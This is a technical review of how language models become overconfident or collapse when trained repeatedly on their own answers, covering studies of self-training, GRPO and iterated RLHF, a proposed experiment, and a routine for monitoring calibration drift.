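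One part of this chain is true by definition, since likely answers appear more often in a sample. Leng and colleagues found that reward models prefer high stated confidence whether or not the answer is right. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) measured how confidence changes when a model trains on its own answers for several rounds with no judge. Nobody seems to have tested the whole chain with fresh human preferences in each round.

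The chain also uses "confidence" to mean both an answer's probability, which determines how often it is sampled, and how certain its wording sounds. A human judge sees only the wording. A policy can phrase an answer cautiously despite giving it 95% probability, or firmly assert one it gives only 20%. The chain holds only if more probable answers are also worded more confidently, or if the judge uses the policy's own probabilities, as some self-rewarding loops do.

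### Five rounds of training on a model's own answers

Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B write short answers to 3,000 trivia questions, then trained it on those answers, right or wrong, for two epochs. The resulting model answered the same questions in the next round. They ran five rounds with three random seeds and tested each model on 600 multiple-choice questions from outside the training pool.

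The starting model was overconfident, averaging 96.3% confidence with 57.3% accuracy. Almost anything that lowers the confidence of a model this overconfident also improves its ECE, so Sumit and colleagues calibrated the starting model first. They fitted a temperature (about 10.5) on half of the test questions, applied the same temperature to the final model, and subtracted accuracy from average confidence on the other half. They call the result calibration drift. A positive drift means the model has become overconfident since the start.

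| | Start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Calibration drift | Near 0 | +0.049 |
| Accuracy among the most confident fifth | 86.7% | 80.0% |

Accuracy and AUROC barely changed, but the model ended about five points overconfident. Without the initial calibration, ECE rose by only 0.015, because average confidence was already 96.3% and could not rise much further.

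Of the 120 questions in the most confident fifth, the starting model got 16 wrong and the final models got 24 wrong on average, so errors rose by half among the answers users have most reason to trust. AUROC does not show this clearly because it gives every pair of right and wrong answers equal weight. Average precision, which gives more weight to the most confident answers, fell from 0.782 to 0.741, a statistically significant drop in every seed. Adjusting confidence with a single temperature should not be expected to correct this increase in confident errors.

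The policy also became less varied. Its average entropy per token on its own answers fell 60% over four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats. On average, it kept 79.5% of its entropy each round ($0.795^4 \approx 0.4$). This is compounding in the sense that each round shrinks what the last one left. It is less clear whether overconfidence compounds in the same way, because the drift figure, which averages about one point a round, compares only the first and last models.

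### Why a model's own samples need not sharpen it

Training on likely answers doesn't automatically make them more likely. Suppose a model trains to imitate answers drawn exactly from its own distribution. The average gradient of the log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Suppose a policy gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%. For a given step size, sampling A raises the log-odds of A by 0.4 units, and sampling B lowers them by 0.6. The average change is $0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0$, because A is sampled more often but each sample of A moves the policy less.

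This result covers only the average of a small update. Individual samples still push the policy one way or the other, and those pushes may not cancel out in a short run. But the result does mean that steady sharpening needs another cause, and the loop that Sumit and colleagues studied had two such causes.

One was truncated sampling. The loop used top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest. If one token has a probability of 96%, the sampler always picks it, so every sample raises its probability further. Steps like this produced 73% of the model's tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds. Truncation therefore reinforces itself, because the sampler removes more of a sharper model's variety.

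The other cause was that the model trained twice on the one answer it wrote to each question. By the second pass the policy had changed, so the answer no longer represented it. In the extreme case, a model memorises its samples. Over many questions like the example above, it would give nearly 100% probability to A on 60% of them and to B on the other 40%. The average probability of A would still be 60%, but if A is right 60% of the time, the accuracy of the model's most probable answer would fall from 60% to 52%, while its confidence in that answer would rise to nearly 100%.

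Sumit and colleagues removed the two causes separately and then together.

| Loop | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Standard: two passes, truncated sampling | 79.5% |
| Two passes, no truncation | 85.6% |
| Half of the answers, two passes | 88.1% |
| All answers, one pass | 94.4% |
| All answers, one pass, no truncation | 100.3% |

With both changes, entropy stayed flat, as the derivation predicts. Sumit and colleagues attribute most of the sharpening to repetition. However, training twice on half of the answers, which takes as many steps as training once on all of them, achieved more than half of the improvement. Some of the benefit of a single pass therefore comes from taking fewer training steps. Both runs without truncation used one seed.

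Although entropy stayed flat, the run with both changes ended underconfident, with a drift of −0.073, which is further from zero than the standard loop. A single pass with truncation left on ended at −0.017. Sumit and colleagues recommend both changes as an easy way to protect against overconfidence, but their results support the single pass much better than they support switching truncation off.

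### When a reward enters the loop

A judge that gives A a reward of one and B a reward of zero breaks the balance, because a sample of B no longer pushes the policy. In ordinary policy-gradient training, the average push towards A is then $p(1-p)$ units, where $p$ is the probability of A. The push is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ at 60% but only 0.05 at 95%. The feedback in this simple case therefore slows down rather than accelerating as the policy becomes more certain, though only the KL penalty stops it short of certainty.

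GRPO weakens this brake because it divides each reward's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With the same two answers, the push becomes $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.49 at $p = 0.6$ and still 0.22 at $p = 0.95$.

The same division can ruin a model's probability estimates even when the reward is designed to encourage accurate ones. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the reward is the negative Brier score of the model's prediction. If the event happens, a prediction of 90% scores 0.08 higher than one of 70%. If it doesn't, 90% scores 0.32 lower. The average difference is $0.8 \times 0.08 - 0.2 \times 0.32 = 0$, so neither prediction has an advantage and the policy stays around 80%. GRPO's division makes the two differences the same size. Since 90% scores higher four times out of five, training then pushes the policy towards the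 highest number it can state.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows this pattern on synthetic data with known probabilities. Models trained with GRPO came to predict the highest available probability for outcomes with more than an even chance, and the lowest for the rest. Their ECE was 0.24, compared with less than 0.01 for models trained with PPO, a related algorithm called RLOO, or GRPO without the division. Making ten updates on each batch instead of one gave nearly identical results, so repeated fitting isn't equally harmful in every kind of training.

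GRPO's normalisation may also have contributed to the rise in confidence that Ma and colleagues measured on AIME problems. As average confidence rose, the variance in confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. When nearly all confidence scores are that close together, they give users little help in telling strong answers from weak ones.

Training on correct labels neither guarantees good calibration nor reliably damages it. In *EpiCaR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) trained six Llama and Qwen models for three rounds on their own solutions to maths problems, keeping only those with the right final answer. ECE rose in three models and fell in three, while AUROC rose in four and fell in two, so the results don't support the paper's claim that calibration consistently worsened. The only large change in ECE was in Qwen3-4B, where it rose from 0.093 to 0.273 while AUROC improved from 0.676 to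 0.765.

Their remedy, EpiCaR, also keeps the wrong solutions. The model still imitates only correct solutions, but it also learns to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether a solution is right. This gave a higher AUROC than ordinary self-training in all six models. ECE was lower in four models and higher in the two smallest, and on GSM8K, which the training didn't include, Qwen3-8B's ECE rose from 0.215 to 0.364. Learning to rank right answers above wrong ones evidently doesn't fix the overall level of confidence.

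### What the remedies change

Sumit and colleagues also tried several changes to the loss and the data. An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens. Truncated cross-entropy ignores tokens to which the model already gives a probability above 90%. The focal loss multiplies each token's loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the token's probability. At γ = 2, a token with a probability of 90% counts a hundredth as much as usual, and one at 50% counts a quarter as much. For the last row of the table, they replaced half of the model's answers with the dataset's correct answers, a standard defence against the loss of variety in models that train on generated text.

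| Training | Drift | AUROC | Accuracy, most confident fifth | ECE, original temperature | ECE, entropy matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | +0.049 | 0.704 | 80.0% | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| One pass | −0.017 | 0.727 | 84.4% | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.000 | 0.715 | 83.1% | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −0.019 | 0.714 | 83.1% | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.742 | 90.8% | 0.147 | 0.094 |
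| Two untruncated samples per question | −0.069 | 0.742 | 88.3% | 0.112 | 0.089 |
| Half supplied answers | −0.190 | 0.720 | 88.1% | 0.192 | 0.074 |

No remedy both kept confidence at the right level and clearly improved the ranking. The focal loss and the extra samples raised AUROC but left the model underconfident. Supplied answers lowered the uncalibrated ECE by 0.072, more than any other remedy in the table, but they left a calibrated model 19 points underconfident, the worst drift of any remedy. A developer who tracked only the uncalibrated ECE would have picked supplied answers.

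Another test more closely matches the chain's second link, in which a judge favours confident answers. Sumit and colleagues kept the half of each round's answers in which the model was most confident. Drift reached +0.046, compared with −0.003 when they kept a random half, and entropy fell faster. The result agrees in direction with the hypothesis, but they ran the confident half only once.

The entropy-matching column shows results after a correction that needs no labelled answers. After each round, the developer picks the temperature at which the model's average entropy on a set of questions equals that of the calibrated starting model. Suppose the calibrated model assigns 80% probability to its chosen answer on two-option questions, which is an entropy of 0.50 nats. A later model assigns 94%, or 0.23 nats. A temperature of 2 brings the probability back to 80% and the entropy back to 0.50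 nats.

Entropy matching gave an ECE within 0.010 of that from refitting the temperature on labels, for every method except label smoothing. This is weak evidence for the standard loop because there was almost nothing to correct, and refitting on labels lowered ECE only from 0.090 to 0.089. With about 300 held-out questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.06 by chance. Runs that drifted a long way provide better evidence. When Qwen3-8B trained only on supplied answers, its ECE was 0.247 with the original temperature and 0.057 after entropy matching.

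Entropy matching assumes that the model should be as uncertain now as it was at the start. This was nearly true for Sumit and colleagues, whose models' accuracy hardly changed, but it won't be true in a loop that improves accuracy. If preference training with good labels raises accuracy from 70% to 85%, entropy ought to fall, and matching the old entropy would hold the model's confidence near 70%. A developer who has labelled questions should refit on them, and use entropy matching as a stopgap when accuracy is stable.

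Sumit and colleagues' best combination was the focal loss followed by entropy matching, which had an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.699 for the standard loop followed by entropy matching. Its ECE was about the same as the standard loop's. With three seeds, they couldn't separate the effect of the focal loss from the effect of training less. All of these comparisons use one small model and measure its confidence on multiple-choice letters, although it was trained on written answers.

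### Calibrating once or after every round

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, also report overconfidence that grows over rounds, but most of their rounds involve no training. The model answers a question, writes feedback on its answer and then revises it. Even for the fine-tuned versions, the researchers trained the model once on examples of self-correction and then prompted it in the same way. A model rereading its own work is a different mechanism from a policy learning from its samples.

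Llama-2-7B-chat and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were tested on MMLU. With basic prompting, Llama-2's accuracy fell and its ECE rose over the rounds. The distilled model's ECE started high and stayed high. In both models, high-confidence answers were less accurate by the fifth round. An earlier study, *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness* (2024), found that ECE rose sharply between the first and second answers when a model was simply asked to answer again. That looks more like a single jump than a gradual build-up.

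Huang and colleagues then compared calibrating once before the revisions, once after them, and after every revision. They used a small trained network to choose the temperature for each kind of question. In their abstract, they describe calibrating after every revision as the best way to reduce ECE, but in their introduction and conclusion they favour calibrating once at the end. Their results support calibrating once at the end, which gave a markedly lower ECE than either alternative. For Llama-2, both alternatives gave a much higher ECE than revision with no calibration.

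A calibration fitted before the revisions understandably goes out of date. The failure of repeated calibration is harder to explain, since that schedule also ends with a calibration step. Huang and colleagues suggest that each revision dilutes the previous calibration's effect. For a training loop, the safest reading is that the last correction must fit the model that users will receive. Intermediate corrections are still useful for measurement, provided they don't change the next round's training data.

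Retraining a separate confidence model each round can also keep it matched to the policy. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, trained a second network to predict whether each of the policy's answers was right, and retrained it on new answers after every policy update. The policy's reward included the accuracy of those predictions. On maths problems, AUROC and the Brier score improved in the second round and hardly changed in the third.

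On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the method's AUROC was 0.800, compared with 0.596 for stated confidence trained with RLCR. Updating the policy against the first confidence model cut ECE from 0.087 to 0.055, but the final ECE, after the confidence model was also updated, was 0.107. The updated confidence model may therefore still need its own temperature scaling. It also overfits easily, and longer training on the same data worsened its Brier score on unfamiliar datasets from 0.184 to 0.258.

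### When accuracy collapses

Some training loops fail so badly that calibration becomes a secondary concern. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on programming problems using REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, and a program that checked each solution. The share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. This was a single run, but shorter runs with several seeds and two model sizes showed the same rise and fall.

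The training reward itself collapsed here, unlike in the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, so errors by the judge can't be the main explanation. Lin suggests continued training narrowed the policy around brittle patterns. Unstable updates seem at least as likely, because the algorithm didn't normalise its rewards.

A KL penalty didn't help. In three consecutive runs of 50 steps, the models with a fixed penalty ended at 7%, 10% and 8%, while those without one ended at 6%, 75% and 22%. Lin's explanation is that each run's penalty tied the policy to the damaged model from the previous run, so the moving reference model preserved errors.

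The starting checkpoint mattered a great deal, as a new 20-step run ended at 81% from the step-50 checkpoint and at zero from the step-150 checkpoint. Over chains of ten 20-step runs, the 7-billion-parameter model finished at 11.8% with REINFORCE and 20.7% with GRPO. A rule that started the next run from the best checkpoint and shortened that run reached 22.2%. Both methods lost about 17 points between the peak and the end of each run, so GRPO mainly improved what carried over to the next run.

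Lin didn't measure confidence. If confidence stayed high while accuracy fell from 81% to almost zero, the calibration error would have been far larger than any in Sumit and colleagues' loop.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to track answer calibration round by round in iterated RLHF with fresh preference labels. Wolf and colleagues came close, running four rounds, but they didn't measure the policy's confidence in its answers. Neither Sumit and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues used preference labels.

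The experiment would need at least six arms, all starting from the same SFT model and using the same total number of human labels.

| Arm | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Static DPO on the SFT model's responses | Baseline with no loop |
| Online training with a frozen reward model | Shows the effect of fresh responses |
| Iterated RLHF, continuing from the latest policy | Shows the effect of fresh labels |
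| Iterated RLHF, restarting from the SFT model each round | Shows whether errors carry over in the policy's weights |
| Iterated RLHF, with expressions of confidence removed before judging | Shows whether the judge's taste for confidence matters |
| Iterated RLHF with a calibration loss | Tests a remedy |

All arms should use the same policy-training algorithm where possible, or the comparison with static DPO will mix the effect of the loss with that of the data. Restarting each cycle from the initial model may well help. Roe and colleagues found that traits generally didn't grow under this setup, and Chen and colleagues' formula predicts more concentration when the reference model follows the policy. One candidate remedy is *CATTO* (2026), which adds a term to the preference loss that constrains the model's predicted probabilities during training.

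The test questions need known answers and should never appear in training. They should include both multiple-choice and written-answer questions, because a model's confidence can change on one kind and not the other. A researcher needs about 2,200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 87% to 80% among the fifth of answers the model is most confident about, which is about 440 answers.

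After each round, the researcher should measure answer probability, stated confidence and self-evaluation on every question. For each of these three measures, the researcher should then calculate drift, AUROC and accuracy among the most confident fifth. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) offers another useful measure, the share of wrong responses in which the policy is more confident than the reference model. Human labels on the new responses would show the true reward and whether the reward model stays calibrated at high scores.

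The experiment would need at least five rounds, with several seeds per arm. If drift grows from 2 points to 4, 6, 8 and 10, overconfidence is accumulating. If it goes from 5 to 6 and stays there, nearly all of it comes from the first round. The researcher should also compare the arms at equal KL divergence, because five rounds may move the policy further than one, and the extra distance could explain the extra confidence without any feedback between rounds.

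### Monitoring a loop in practice

A developer doesn't have to wait for this experiment to find out whether a particular loop is drifting. The routine needs only a set of questions with known answers and a few minutes of computation per round:

1. Before the first round, fit a temperature on half of the questions and check it on the other half. Swap the halves and average the results.
2. After every round, apply the original temperature without refitting it. Record average confidence minus accuracy, AUROC, and accuracy among the most confident fifth.
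3. Refit the temperature separately for any model that will reach users, and keep the original for tracking.

With 2,200 questions and an accuracy near 70%, the margin of error is about two percentage points. The developer should store log-probabilities at full precision. In Sumit and colleagues' starting model, 283 of 600 answers had a confidence of at least 0.999999, and rounding would have turned many of them into ties and distorted AUROC. Temperature scaling applies to answer probabilities and self-evaluation. For stated confidence, the developer can instead fit a curve that maps each stated number to the accuracy observed at that number.

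Suppose two loops start from the same calibrated model and give these results after three rounds:

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | AUROC | Accuracy, most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 70% | 0.75 | 90% |
| Loop A | 72% | 81% | 0.75 | 91% |
| Loop B | 72% | 74% | 0.68 | 81% |

Loop A has drifted by nine points, but it ranks its answers as well as before, so a new temperature should fix most of the problem. Loop B has drifted by only two points and would pass a check based on average confidence, but its ranking has worsened and its most confident answers contain nearly twice as many errors. Its developer should go back to an earlier checkpoint and change the training, perhaps by making a single pass over each batch or sampling more than one answer per question.

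Entropy and variety are poor substitutes for these checks. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 rounds in which Qwen3-4B generated its own maths questions and trained on its majority answers. Accuracy peaked in round four and later declined, but policy entropy and two measures of variety fluctuated without predicting the decline. Training a small language model on each round's data and testing how well it predicted the next round's provided a better signal. By round three, before accuracy peaked, the new data was no harder to predict than the old.

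Checking only between rounds can also catch a collapse too late. In Lin's 20-step runs, the collapse typically began around step 17. A developer should therefore test accuracy on a small sample of questions every few steps, save a checkpoint each time, and start the next round from the best checkpoint if the latest has begun to fail.
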